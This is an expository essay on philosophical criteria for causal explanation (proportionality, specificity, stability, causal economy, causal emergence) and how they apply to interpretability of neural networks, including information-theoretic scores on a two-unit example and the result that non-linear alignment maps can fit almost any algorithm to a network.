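A causal claim that covers more cases can be a riskier guide to action. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with one version of a gene. Among patients with another version, it cures some and harms others, and no one can find a manageable rule for predicting which. The claim "the treatment causes recovery" covers every patient it cures. Adding "in patients with the first version" leaves out some of those patients but makes the claim safer to act on. Which claim is more useful depends on whether a doctor cares more about curing as many people as possible or about avoiding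 harm.

### Two senses of specificity

A radio's power switch and its tuning dial both affect what we hear. The switch gives us sound or silence, while the dial lets us choose among many stations. Woodward uses this contrast to explain fine-grained influence, a notion adapted from David Lewis. It requires a mapping from states of the cause to states of the effect that comes close to meeting these conditions:

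- The cause and the effect each have many states.
- Setting the cause to a given state reliably produces the same state of the effect.
- Not too many states of the cause produce the same state of the effect.
- For most states of the effect, some state of the cause produces it.

The switch's positions map one-to-one onto sound and silence, but the switch has little fine-grained influence because the cause and the effect each have only two states. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, therefore treats the number of states and the closeness to a one-to-one mapping as two separate dimensions of specificity.

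In its other sense, specificity means that one cause has one effect. Ideally, the cause affects nothing else of the relevant kind, and nothing else of that kind causes the effect. Smoking isn't specific in this sense, because it contributes to many diseases. A dial that changed the volume along with the station would still have fine-grained influence over the station, but it would have more than one effect.

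This sense of specificity also matters for experiments. Woodward borrows an example that goes back to John Locke. Pounding an almond changes its color, but it changes so much else that it is a poor way to find out what the color does. Zeroing neurons can also change too much. In Yavuz's test on capitals, it removed a constant that later layers relied on.

### DNA and the machinery of the cell

Biologists often say that genes carry instructions and that the rest of the cell is machinery that executes them. Critics reply that singling out the genes is arbitrary because a cell needs both. Fine-grained influence offers a reason to single out the genes.

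To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), then reads the mRNA three letters at a time, adding an amino acid for each triplet. Changing the DNA's letters can produce an enormous number of different proteins, though the mapping isn't quite one-to-one because several triplets can stand for the same amino acid. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that makes the copy, is just as necessary, but tampering with it affects whether the cell makes a protein and how fast, not which amino acids the protein contains. DNA therefore has more specific control over the protein than polymerase does.

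In 2007 the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters combined this idea with a requirement about actual variation. A cause is an actual difference maker if its actual variation within a population at least partly accounts for actual variation in the effect. Waters argued that in bacteria, DNA is the only actual difference maker for the cell's RNA sequences. In animals and plants, splicing agents can cut and join the same RNA copy in different ways, so they are also actual difference makers. Waters still gives DNA priority in these organisms because it is more specific.

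In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Franklin-Hall (2015) objects that, on Waters's account, the choice of population determines which cause counts as the explanation. Suppose that both a gene and temperature affect the eye color of fruit flies. If we compare a red-eyed fly with flies raised at the same temperature that have a different version of the gene, the gene explains its red eyes. If we compare it with genetically identical flies raised at other temperatures, temperature explains them. The fly is the same in both comparisons, and Waters offers no rule for choosing the population.

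Weber adds cases in which there is no variation to explain. The precursors of red blood cells make only hemoglobin, and a famous early experiment on the genetic code used an artificial RNA made of one repeated letter. In both cases, RNA seems to play its usual role without being an actual difference maker. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* gives the reply that the experiment is not a real counterexample, because genes vary outside the laboratory. But this again depends on which population we choose.

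Fine-grained influence alone doesn't single out genes either. Transfer RNA (tRNA) molecules match each triplet to its amino acid. Weber points out that someone who held the mRNA fixed and kept swapping the tRNAs while the cell built a protein could make any amino acid sequence of the same length. The tRNAs would then have as much fine-grained influence as the mRNA, although biologists count them as machinery.

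Weber's solution is to consider only biologically normal interventions. These are changes that natural processes such as mutation could bring about and that the organism can survive. Changes to a gene usually meet both conditions. Changing the set of tRNAs would alter the cell's other proteins and kill the cell, and swapping tRNAs for just one protein doesn't happen in nature. Of the remaining causes, DNA and mRNA have the most fine-grained influence.

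That ranking still depends on how we weight the possible changes. In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) show that a cause's specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states. Weber reports that, by their measure, the actual variation in splicing can be more specific than the actual variation in DNA. Weber replies that specificity should be judged by the variation that could normally occur, and that mutations could produce far more proteins than splicing could. Both results can be correct, because they concern different ranges of variation.

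### Where the criteria pull apart

A radio's power switch is a coarser control than its dial, and a more stable one, because it works whatever stations are on the air. The dial is more specific, but it has an effect only when the radio is on, the antenna is working and there is more than one station to receive.

Whether the switch or the dial is the proportional cause depends on the effect we want to explain. The switch explains why the radio is making any sound, and the dial explains why it is playing this station rather than another. Similarly, describing the effect of Mary's gene as risk-taking makes the causal claim more stable, but the claim no longer explains why she jumped off a bridge instead of driving too fast.

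Stability and specificity could also conflict in language models. Swapping the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for "California" ones changes which capital the model names. Suppose that ablating some large component ruined the answer to every question about capitals, while swapping the features worked only for questions that named a city. The component would be the more stable cause, but the features would be more specific. A researcher would care more about the component when checking whether the model will answer at all, and more about the features when trying to change a particular answer.

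### Balancing stability against coverage

Proportionality rewarded coverage, which led to near-empty explanations such as "the pigeon saw red, or got food, or was tickled". Franklin-Hall considers whether also rewarding stability could counteract this. A red target makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from its eyes are intact. Food may need moving air to carry its smell. The disjunction depends on all these conditions, so it is less stable than "red" alone. Balancing coverage against stability might then favor an explanation at a sensible intermediate level.

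However, we can construct a variable that scores perfectly on both. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the possible ways of making the pigeon peck, and let B₁, B₂ and so on be all the background conditions that each one needs. Then define

V = 1 if (C₁ and B₁) or (C₂ and B₂) or (C₃ and B₃) …, and V = 0 otherwise.

V satisfies Woodward's original condition for proportionality, because its two values correspond to pecking and not pecking. It covers every way of producing a peck, and no change in the background can disrupt it, because it already includes the conditions it needs. V therefore involves no trade-off, but no scientist would explain a peck this way. Franklin-Hall remarks that, by these standards, Molière's joke explanation that opium puts people to sleep because of its sleep-inducing power would be at fault partly for including too much.

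The best reply is that V gets its stability by merging separate variables. The color of the target and the brightness of the room can vary independently, so by Woodward's test they don't belong in one variable. Blanchard's argument against the simpler disjunction also applies to V, because we can't learn from it that changing the target's color alone would have prevented the peck.

This reply blocks V but doesn't supply a rule for trading coverage against stability among the variables that remain.

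### Causal economy

In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, Franklin-Hall instead proposes trading stability against the amount of information in the explanation. The best explanation makes the event as stable as possible for the least information. Stability here is a property of the event rather than the causal relation, and an event is stable if it would still have happened had many other things been slightly different.

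An explanation costs more the more ways the world could be that it rules out. To find out what it delivers, we start with a set of possible worlds that differ from ours by small physical changes at some earlier time, and let each one run forward. The number in which the event happens is its baseline stability. We then repeat the process, inserting the cited cause wherever it is missing, and count again to get the construct stability. The difference is what the explanation delivers:

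stability boost = construct stability − baseline stability.

The best explanations have the highest ratio of stability boost to cost.

Suppose there are 1,000 nearby versions of a forest. Someone drops a lit cigarette in 300 of them, and 290 burn. If we insert a cigarette into the other 700, the number that burn rises to 960, so the cigarette's boost is 670. Oxygen is already present in all 1,000, so inserting it changes nothing and its boost is 0. This is why we explain a forest fire by the cigarette, even though the fire needed oxygen just as much. In a factory that pumps out its oxygen, many of the nearby versions would lack oxygen, so its presence could be a good explanation of a fire.

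The same ratio favors leaving out detail. If a ball has rolled to the bottom of a bowl, "someone released it somewhere inside the rim" assumes much less than the exact point of release and still makes the outcome nearly certain. Black-box explanations can therefore score higher than more detailed ones, which is impossible if we judge explanations by how many what-if questions they answer. Several explanations can also tie, if those that assume more raise the outcome's probability correspondingly more.

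Franklin-Hall accepts that some of the settings are conventional, including when the small changes begin and how many there can be. The proposal must also rule out disjunctions, which can contain little information and still give a large boost, so Franklin-Hall's 2015 paper adds a cohesion requirement. It must be possible to move between any two physical states that realize the cited cause without passing through a state that doesn't. This is weaker than requiring a convex region, so it doesn't exclude W, the variable for any state of a layer that leads to "Scar", at the end of a network either.

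Weber objects that causal economy can't explain why biologists single out mRNA. A cell needs both mRNA and tRNA to make a protein, so Weber thinks the two give about the same boost. Franklin-Hall could answer that a cell's tRNAs are more like the oxygen in a forest. If nearly every nearby world already contains them, inserting them adds little, whereas a particular mRNA may easily be missing. But this answer doesn't address Weber's deeper point, which is that biologists also value mRNA because changing it would produce other proteins. The boost doesn't reflect this, because it measures how firmly a cause secures one outcome.

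### What to vary in a neural network

To apply these criteria to a network, researchers first have to decide what stays fixed, what changes and what they measure. Suppose the claim is that a model answers "Scar" when it represents the main character as Simba. The wording of the riddle is background, so a researcher can test stability by rewording it, translating it or adding irrelevant text. The question is also background, because the claim doesn't mention it, but if the prompt asks whom the main character marries, the model should answer "Nala" instead. We can narrow the claim to questions about who killed the character's father, or broaden it to say that the representation makes the model give facts about Simba.

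Ablation baselines need more care because they can play two roles. The value that replaces the activation of the component under study is the alternative state of the cause, not part of the background. If zeroing a neuron changes the answer but setting it to its average doesn't, that alone doesn't show that the neuron's effect is unstable, because the two experiments compared its normal state with different alternatives. In a sufficiency test, the researcher also replaces the activations of all the other components, and those values are background. A circuit that works only when the other components are at their averages is less stable than one that also works when they take values from other prompts.

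Weber's idea of a normal intervention suggests a limit on the replacement values. Researchers could prefer values that the model produces on real prompts and that leave the rest of its behavior intact. This would rule out multiplying an activation by a thousand, and would often rule out setting it to zero. It wouldn't settle every case, because patching can combine two ordinary activations that never otherwise occur together. A network also has no equivalent of an organism's survival, so researchers have to decide which other abilities an intervention must leave intact.

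Retrained copies raise Waters's question about populations. When one model answers many prompts, its weights stay the same, so differences in its activations account for the differences between answers. When copies trained from different random starting points get the same prompt, differences in their weights account for any difference in their answers. The same neuron number usually doesn't pick out a corresponding neuron in another copy, so an explanation that cites neuron 4,012 can't be stable across copies, while one that cites a two-step algorithm might be. This counts against the neuron-level explanation only if we want to explain what models trained this way do. If we want to explain one particular model's answer, the copies are separate systems, not changes in that model's background.

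Fine-tuning the later layers, which means training them further after the model is finished, can change which states lead to "Scar", and then W's original grouping fails. No change of prompt can disrupt W, because W already takes in the layer's complete state. We could include the weights in W to protect it, but weights and activations can vary independently, so Woodward's test would count them as separate variables. "The character is Simba" may or may not survive the same fine-tuning. Stability can distinguish it from W only if researchers include changes to the weights and test both.

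The choice of outputs matters most for specificity. If the only outcomes are "Scar" and "Simba", researchers can observe at most two results from changing a component. To test whether a component has finer control over the output, they could swap in representations of many characters and check whether each one produces the right killer. To test whether one cause has only one effect, they would also have to look at other outputs. A representation of Simba that the model uses for every question about him will fail this test because it affects many answers, even though that is what makes it useful. Backup heads violate the ideal that each effect has only one cause, since more than one component can produce the same answer.

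Researchers also have to decide how much each case counts. Suppose one component distinguishes among 50 obscure characters, and another distinguishes only between the two characters users ask about most. The first is more specific if every character counts equally, but the second may be more specific if characters are weighted by how often users ask about them.

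## Measuring the criteria on a redundant network

We can calculate proportionality and specificity once we have chosen which states of a network to test and how much weight to give each one. A network with two units is enough to show how this works.

The two units, U1 and U2, are each either on or off, and a behavior B occurs if at least one of them is on. An experimenter tosses a fair coin for each unit to decide whether to switch it on, so each of the four joint states (both off, only U1 on, only U2 on, both on) occurs a quarter of the time. Because the units are redundant, switching off U1 stops B only when U2 is also off.

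### From uncertainty to scores

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a variable, in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions we would have to ask to find out the variable's value. One coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, so the joint state of the two units has 2. B is easier to guess than a coin toss because it occurs three times out of four, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. The general formula is

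H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about one variable that disappears, on average, when we learn the value of another:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. If U1 is on, B is certain. If U1 is off, B depends on the coin toss for U2, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average is 0.5 bits, so U1 carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits of information about B.

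Ordinary mutual information can't distinguish causes from mere correlates. If something upstream switched U1 and an idle third unit on and off together, the idle unit would carry information about B without affecting it. Griffiths and colleagues therefore measured specificity by calculating mutual information from interventions on the cause.

Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, objected that mutual information measures how wide a range of effects a cause controls, but not how close the relationship is to one-to-one. Suppose a gene has four versions in one strain of bacteria, two of which make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In another strain, the gene has only two versions, one of which gives resistance. If all versions are equally likely, the gene carries 1 bit of information about resistance in both strains. But switching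 to a different version always changes resistance in the two-version strain, and changes it only two times in three in the four-version strain.

Bourrat's alternative adds together two kinds of mismatch:

variation of information = H(Y|X) + H(X|Y).

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the effect that remains once the cause is known, and H(X|Y) is detail in the cause that the effect doesn't reflect. Bourrat divides their sum by the joint entropy, H(Y,X), to compare variables of different sizes.

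Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, noticed that these two mismatches correspond to the two parts of Woodward's 2010 condition. They subtract Bourrat's fraction from 1 to get a score for proportionality, and use a different divisor for specificity:

specificity = I(Y;X) / H(Y)

proportionality = I(Y;X) / H(Y,X)

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Specificity is the fraction of the uncertainty about the effect that is removed by setting the cause. Proportionality also penalizes irrelevant detail in the cause, because that detail increases the joint entropy.

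For the joint state of U1 and U2, specificity is 0.81/0.81 = 1, because the joint state determines whether B occurs. Proportionality is only 0.81/2 = 0.41, because the joint state also distinguishes among three ways of producing B. The variable "at least one on" scores 1 on both measures. U1 alone has a specificity of 0.31/0.81 = 0.38 and a proportionality of 0.31/1.5 = 0.21. Half the time, U1's state doesn't determine whether B occurs, and we can't infer from B occurring whether U1 was on.

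Each unit alone carries 0.31 bits about B, but together they carry 0.81, more than the sum of the two. The extra information arises because the effect of each unit depends on the other. U1 carries a full bit about B when U2 is known to be off, and none when U2 is known to be on. Ablating one unit at a time, starting with both on, tests only the case where the other unit is on.

The scores have the same scarlet-and-cyan problem as the condition they formalize. A variable with two values, "both on" and "both off", scores 1 on specificity and proportionality if we test each value half the time, even though it leaves out the two states that reveal the redundancy. Scores are therefore comparable only between variables that cover the same states. Even then, a variable that means "whatever produces B" will always score 1, and "at least one on" means the same thing in this tiny network.

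### Making the effect graded

Suppose each unit, when on, adds the same amount to the logit of some token, and the researcher records the total contribution instead of whether B occurs. The effect is now the number of units on, which is 0, 1 or 2. Exactly one unit is on in half of the cases, neither in a quarter, and both in a quarter, so the effect's entropy is 1.5 bits.

The joint state determines this number, and its only unnecessary detail is which unit is on when just one is, so its proportionality rises to 1.5/2 = 0.75. "At least one on" no longer determines the number, so its proportionality falls to 0.81/1.5 = 0.54.

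| Cause | Specificity to B | Proportionality to B | Specificity to number on | Proportionality to number on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint state of U1 and U2 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Number of units on | 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one on | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| U1 alone | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The units are unchanged, but the joint state now ranks above "at least one on". Two researchers who run the same ablations could reach opposite conclusions if one records whether the model's answer flipped and the other records the margin. If U1 instead contributed twice as much as U2, there would be four different totals, and the joint state would be the perfectly proportional cause.

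In 2017, Arnaud Pocheville, Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz proposed a rule for using the scores to choose the grain as well as to compare candidates. As Bourrat describes it, we should merge states in whatever way keeps the most mutual information with the least entropy. For B, the joint state and "at least one on" both carry 0.81 bits of mutual information, but the joint state has 2 bits of entropy and the other has only 0.81, so the rule selects "at least one on". For the graded effect, it selects the number of units on.

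The rule works for one experiment at a time. In Bourrat's bacteria, it would merge the two resistant versions in the first strain into one state. Setting that state would mean choosing at random between two different mutations, whereas the corresponding intervention in the second strain makes one definite change. Someone comparing many strains would do better to keep the mutations separate, since they may have different effects in other strains. Similarly, merging "only U1 on" with "only U2 on" loses nothing if B is the only behavior under study, but the two units may do different things on other prompts. Bourrat admits that this leaves open which class of cases to compare, and that different classes could favor different grains.

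### Does a coarse cause ever win?

Gebharter and Eronen used the scores to test a popular argument that mental states can be causes in their own right because they are more proportional to behavior than the brain states that realize them.

Their model has a fine cause with four equally likely states, x₁ to x₄, and an effect with two. The effect takes one value after x₁ or x₂ and the other after x₃ or x₄. A coarse variable that groups the states in these pairs has a proportionality of 1, compared with 0.5 for the fine variable. If the coarse variable puts x₃ in the wrong group, its proportionality falls to 0.21. A coarse variable therefore improves on the fine one only if its boundaries are in the right places, which we have to find by experiment.

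We can draw the boundary badly in the two-unit network too. "Both on" against "not both on" is just as coarse as "at least one on" against "both off", but its proportionality to B is only 0.08, because "not both on" mixes two states that produce B with one that doesn't. A researcher who assumed that the units work together might choose this variable, but the raw joint state would be a better choice, with a score of 0.41.

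A coarse cause is always at least as proportional as its realizers if it is realization-insensitive, meaning that each of its values has the same probabilistic effect however it is realized. "At least one on" is realization-insensitive for B, because all three ways of realizing it produce B. It is not realization-insensitive for the number of units on, because switching on both units gives a different result from switching on one.

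Philosophers who defend mental causation, including Christian List and Peter Menzies, have argued that most higher-level causal relations are realization-insensitive. Gebharter and Eronen think such relations are much rarer. If a mental state produces its effect with probability 0.70 when one brain state realizes it and 0.69 when another does, that difference is enough to make the relation realization-sensitive. Small differences like this are likely to be common in a system as complex as a brain.

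The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a coarse cause to score higher than a finer one. Suppose B is certain when both units are on but has a probability of only 0.9 when just one is. "At least one on" is then no longer realization-insensitive, but its proportionality to B is still higher than the joint state's (0.57 versus 0.29), because it leaves out a lot of irrelevant detail while losing only a little information. Gebharter and Eronen give a similar example and conclude that no general argument can establish how often the coarse cause will score higher.

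Specificity behaves differently. In the same noisy version of the network, the joint state scores 0.73 and "at least one on" scores 0.70, because the joint state also reveals whether B is certain or merely likely. Gebharter and Eronen show that a coarse cause can never be more specific than its realizers. The fine state fixes the coarse one, so once we know the fine state, learning the coarse one tells us nothing more about the effect:

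I(effect; coarse | fine) = 0.

Merging states can discard information about the effect but can't add any, so the merged description can at best tie with the unmerged one, as in the original network, where both score 1.

### What the result means for explanation

Gebharter and Eronen conclude that proportionality can't support the autonomy of higher-level causes. Like Woodward, they deny that a cause has to be proportional to its effect. They also think proportionality is the wrong measure of causal power because it is symmetric, reflecting how much we can learn about the cause from the effect as well as about the effect from the cause. Specificity measures how much control the cause has over the effect, and by this measure the coarse cause never scores higher than the finer one.

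This part of their argument is convincing. Anyone who can set U1 and U2 separately can do everything that setting "at least one on" allows. If causal autonomy means control over an effect that the realizers don't provide, then "at least one on" lacks causal autonomy.

Gebharter and Eronen's conclusion about explanation depends much more on what we want explanations to do. They assume that a better explanation answers more questions about how the effect would have been different. That makes specificity the deciding factor, so a coarse explanation can tie with a fine one but can't beat it. They see Woodward's revised version of proportionality as a retreat to this position, since it drops the ban on irrelevant detail.

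An example from Kinney and Lombrozo's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* shows how large the difference is. A light has either an ordinary switch or a dial with ten positions, five of which turn it on. Under Woodward's revised version, the switch and the dial are equally good choices of variable, because both give full control over the light. If all ten dial positions are equally likely, the formula above gives the switch a proportionality of 1 and the dial 0.30. Both have a specificity of 1.

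Specificity doesn't penalize detail, so the finest description is always among the highest scoring, whatever the network does. We therefore need another criterion to decide when to stop adding detail. Proportionality works, at least among descriptions that tie on specificity. For example, the joint state and "at least one on" both predict B perfectly, but only the proportionality score reflects that the joint state draws distinctions B doesn't depend on.

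Gebharter and Eronen could point out that a full table of the four joint states already shows that three of them have the same result, so "at least one on" adds no new information about B. With 50 redundant units, however, the table would have about a quadrillion rows, while "at least one on" would stay just as short. Gebharter and Eronen deliberately set aside practical advantages like this, so their result counts against treating a high score as evidence that the coarse variable has causal powers of its own, but not against using proportionality to choose among explanations for people.

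### Effective information

This result seems to contradict the theory of causal emergence, which Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced in 2013. In that theory, a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than the fine description it summarizes.

Their original measure is effective information. A researcher sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and calculates the mutual information between that state and the next one. The measure applies to systems that move from state to state, so we need a rule for how the two units update. Suppose both units will be on at the next step if at least one is on now, and both will stay off if both are off now.

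At the fine grain, the researcher sets each of the four joint states a quarter of the time. The next state is "both on" three times out of four and "both off" otherwise, so effective information is 0.81 bits. At the coarse grain there are two states, "at least one on" and "both off", and the researcher sets each half the time. Each state leads to itself, so effective information is 1 bit, which makes the coarse description better by this measure.

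The proof that merging states can't add information still holds, because it compares descriptions under the same distribution of interventions. The coarse description's advantage in effective information comes entirely from a change in that distribution. The researcher set "both off" a quarter of the time at the fine grain and half the time at the coarse one. If "both off" were set a quarter of the time at both grains, the coarse description would also carry 0.81 bits. If it were set half the time, the four joint states could carry the full bit too.

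In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) defends resetting the weights at each scale. Hoel argues that otherwise we couldn't assess interventions on coarse states independently of the fine ones, and judging how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would mean weighting by the atoms in each. This is a good reason not to insist on equal weights for every microscopic arrangement, but a weaker reason to use equal weights at the coarse grain. According to the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst objected that nothing empirical favors the uniform distribution over others, and that the theory describes causal explanation rather than new causal powers.

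### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel's newer theory starts from two properties of a system's transitions. Determinism is 1 if each state always leads to the same next state, and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 if all next states are equally common overall, and 1 if every state leads to the same one. The score for a scale is

CP = determinism − degeneracy,

where CP stands for "causal primitives". Effective information is this score multiplied by log₂ n, where n is the number of states at that scale. (Hoel also uses "specificity" for 1 − degeneracy, which is a different quantity from the specificity defined above.)

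Dropping the multiplier matters because the multiplier favors descriptions with many states. Consider eight states in two groups of four, where the system jumps at random within its group and never leaves it. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so there is no emergence under the original theory. CP, however, rises from 0.33 for the eight states to 1 for the two groups.

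The newer theory also shares the credit among scales instead of selecting one. We start with the finest description, merge states step by step, and credit each step with the increase in CP it brings. In the two-unit system:

- The four joint states have a CP of 0.41.
- Merging "only U1 on" with "only U2 on" leaves three states, which correspond to the number of units on. CP rises to 0.58, a gain of 0.17.
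- Merging those with "both on" leaves "at least one on" and "both off". CP rises to 1, a gain of 0.42.

Hoel would say that all three descriptions contribute to how the system works, and that the coarsest adds the most to what the finer ones provide.

Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and eight states in 4,140. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extended the method from a single sequence of mergers to every possible grouping, and found that usually only a small share of groupings contribute anything. In one of their six-state systems, the finest description has a CP of 0.63. Merging the states one way raises it to 0.84, while merging them another way into the same number of groups lowers it to 0.13. As with Gebharter and Eronen's misdrawn variable, a coarse description can be much worse than no grouping.

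Causal emergence doesn't depend on one formula. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) examined more than a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, and found cases of it with all of them. This is weaker support than a dozen independent confirmations because, as they also prove, the measures are built from the same few components, which are roughly how reliably a cause produces its effect and how rarely the effect occurs without it.

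Hoel also reports that, unlike the original theory, the new one can detect emergence without resetting the weights. The two-unit system is an example. If we keep the fine-grained weights, so that "at least one on" comes up three-quarters of the time, the coarse description has a CP of 0.81, still about twice the 0.41 of the joint states. But both descriptions now carry exactly the same amount of information, 0.81 bits. The coarse one scores higher because we divide by 1 bit, the most that two states could carry, instead of 2. The score rewards economy here, much as proportionality does, but the coarse description gives no additional control over what happens next.

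In an ordinary neural network, the same activations always lead to the same next activations, apart from deliberate randomness and small rounding effects. Determinism is therefore already 1 at the finest grain, so a coarser grain can increase CP only by lowering degeneracy, which it does by merging states that lead to the same next state. Redundant units create many such states. Causal emergence might be a useful sign of redundancy, but a high score wouldn't show that a model uses the coarse variable as a step in its reasoning.

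According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), some later researchers look for coarse states with high effective information, while also requiring them to predict the fine states to a chosen accuracy. Redundancy makes this prediction requirement harder to satisfy. If the four joint states were equally likely to begin with, and we know only that at least one unit is on, we have a one-in-three chance of guessing the network's exact state.

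### Choosing the interventions

Some conclusions don't depend on how often the researcher tests each state. As long as each of the four joint states has a nonzero probability, the proportionality of "at least one on" to B is 1, and that of the joint state is lower. Gebharter and Eronen's result about specificity also holds for any probabilities, provided that both descriptions use the same ones.

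When each description has a different defect, the weights can decide the ranking. Take the graded effect again, where the joint state includes some unnecessary detail and "at least one on" leaves out something relevant. We can vary how often each unit is on while keeping the two independent:

| How often each unit is on | Proportionality of joint state | Proportionality of "at least one on" |
|---|---|---|
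| 10% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.11 |

If the units are rarely on, they are almost never on together, so "at least one on" nearly always means "exactly one on" and loses little information. If they are usually on, the main uncertainty is whether one or both are on, and "at least one on" doesn't distinguish these. The coarse description is therefore better in one case and the fine one in the other two, even though the mechanism and its effect are the same in all three.

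The number of alternatives also matters. Bourrat compares DNA with the polymerase that copies it, in a simple model where the polymerase is active half the time. With 4 possible DNA sequences, DNA has a proportionality of 0.33 to the resulting RNA and polymerase has 0.50. With 8 sequences the scores are 0.38 and 0.40, and with 16 they are 0.40 and 0.33. Listing more sequences can therefore reverse the ranking without any new knowledge of how cells work.

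Using the frequencies from normal operation would avoid an arbitrary choice, but it can leave the scores undefined. If both units are on for every prompt, neither the units nor B ever varies, so all the entropies are zero and both scores are zero divided by zero. To get a score, the researcher has to switch units off in combinations that the network never produces by itself.

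## Why almost any algorithm can be fitted to a network

Proportionality and specificity scores compare ways of describing a single cause. Saying that a network implements an algorithm is a bigger claim, because an algorithm specifies several intermediate results and how each depends on the others. Interpretability researchers test such claims using causal abstraction, which counts an algorithm as a description of a network if interventions on corresponding parts of the two have matching results. But the researchers have to choose which activations correspond to which step, and if they have enough freedom in that choice, almost any algorithm passes the test.

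### Comparing an algorithm with a network

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study abstract thinking in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The correct answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. For example, the answer is yes for two squares next to two stars, and also for a square and a circle next to a star and a moon. It is no for two squares next to a star and a moon. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons so far have not.

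An obvious algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables:

- B₁ is whether the first pair matches.
- B₂ is whether the second pair matches.
- The answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ have the same value, and no otherwise.

Written this way, the algorithm is a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. We can intervene on it by setting a variable and ignoring its usual rule. If we set B₂ to "match", for example, the answer depends only on the first pair.

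The next step is to find the parts of the network that correspond to each variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small hand-built network in which this is easy. Each object is a single number, x₁ to x₄. One neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for x₂ − x₁. Both output 0 only when the first pair matches, so together they correspond to B₁. Two more neurons compare the second pair in the same way and correspond to B₂. Researchers call this division a partition. Each variable gets its own group of neurons, the groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group.

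Trained networks are rarely this tidy, because training tends to spread information over many neurons at once. Suppose B₁ affects only the sum of two activations, h₁ and h₂, while B₂ affects only the difference between them. No partition of the two neurons separates B₁ from B₂, but a change of coordinates does:

u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₂ − h₁.

An alignment map is a function of this kind. It translates a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates, and the researcher partitions those instead of the neurons. It has to be invertible so that the researcher can translate any coordinates back into activations. The map above is also linear, since each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. It only rotates the axes by 45 degrees and rescales them.

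An interchange intervention tests the proposed correspondence by copying one variable from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Translate both sets of activations into the new coordinates.
3. In the base run, replace the coordinates for one variable, such as B₂, with those from the source run.
4. Translate the result back into activations and let the later layers finish.
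5. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

Suppose the base is two squares next to a star and a moon, and the second pair in the source is two hearts. The correct answer for the base is no. After the swap, the algorithm has "match" for both variables, so its answer changes to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The score depends only on final answers, and guessing would score about 50% on this task.

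Researchers usually choose the algorithm first and then look for it in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Checking every possible correspondence would take too long, so they train the alignment map to make the answers agree. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced this method as distributed alignment search. The method found a rotation that aligned a trained network perfectly with an equality algorithm. It also found a perfect alignment for a variable recording whether one word's meaning entails another's. That representation turned out to consist of smaller representations of the individual words, so the perfect score didn't settle which grain of explanation was right.

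Most later work also uses linear maps, including *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts. The usual justification is that networks seem to store concepts as directions in activation space. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps.

### What happens without the linear restriction

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

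- The possible inputs can be put in a list, which may be infinite. This is true of all strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

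These assumptions are fairly mild for a large language model that can do the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the second one with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The algorithm has to give correct answers, but it can reach them in any way. For example, it could compare the two pairs, or copy the first object into an intermediate variable and do everything else in one step.

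The theorem holds because we can number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and have the alignment map write a code for the input's number into every coordinate. There is room for this because a coordinate that can be any real number has more possible values than there are inputs on the list. The coordinate assigned to B₂ then identifies the whole input, so we can work out from it whether the second pair matches. We could work out any other variable that depends on the input from the same coordinate.

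Suppose we copy the B₂ coordinate from a run on input 42 into a run on input 17. That coordinate now has the code for 42 and the rest have the code for 17, a combination that no input produces. The map has to translate this combination back into some pattern of activations, and we can choose which. We work out what the algorithm would output with B₂ taken from input 42 and everything else from input 17, then choose an unused pattern that makes the later layers give that output. There are more such patterns than possible swaps, so one is always available. If the algorithm's variables occupy several layers, the proof repeats this construction in each of them and uses the spare coordinates to record earlier swaps.

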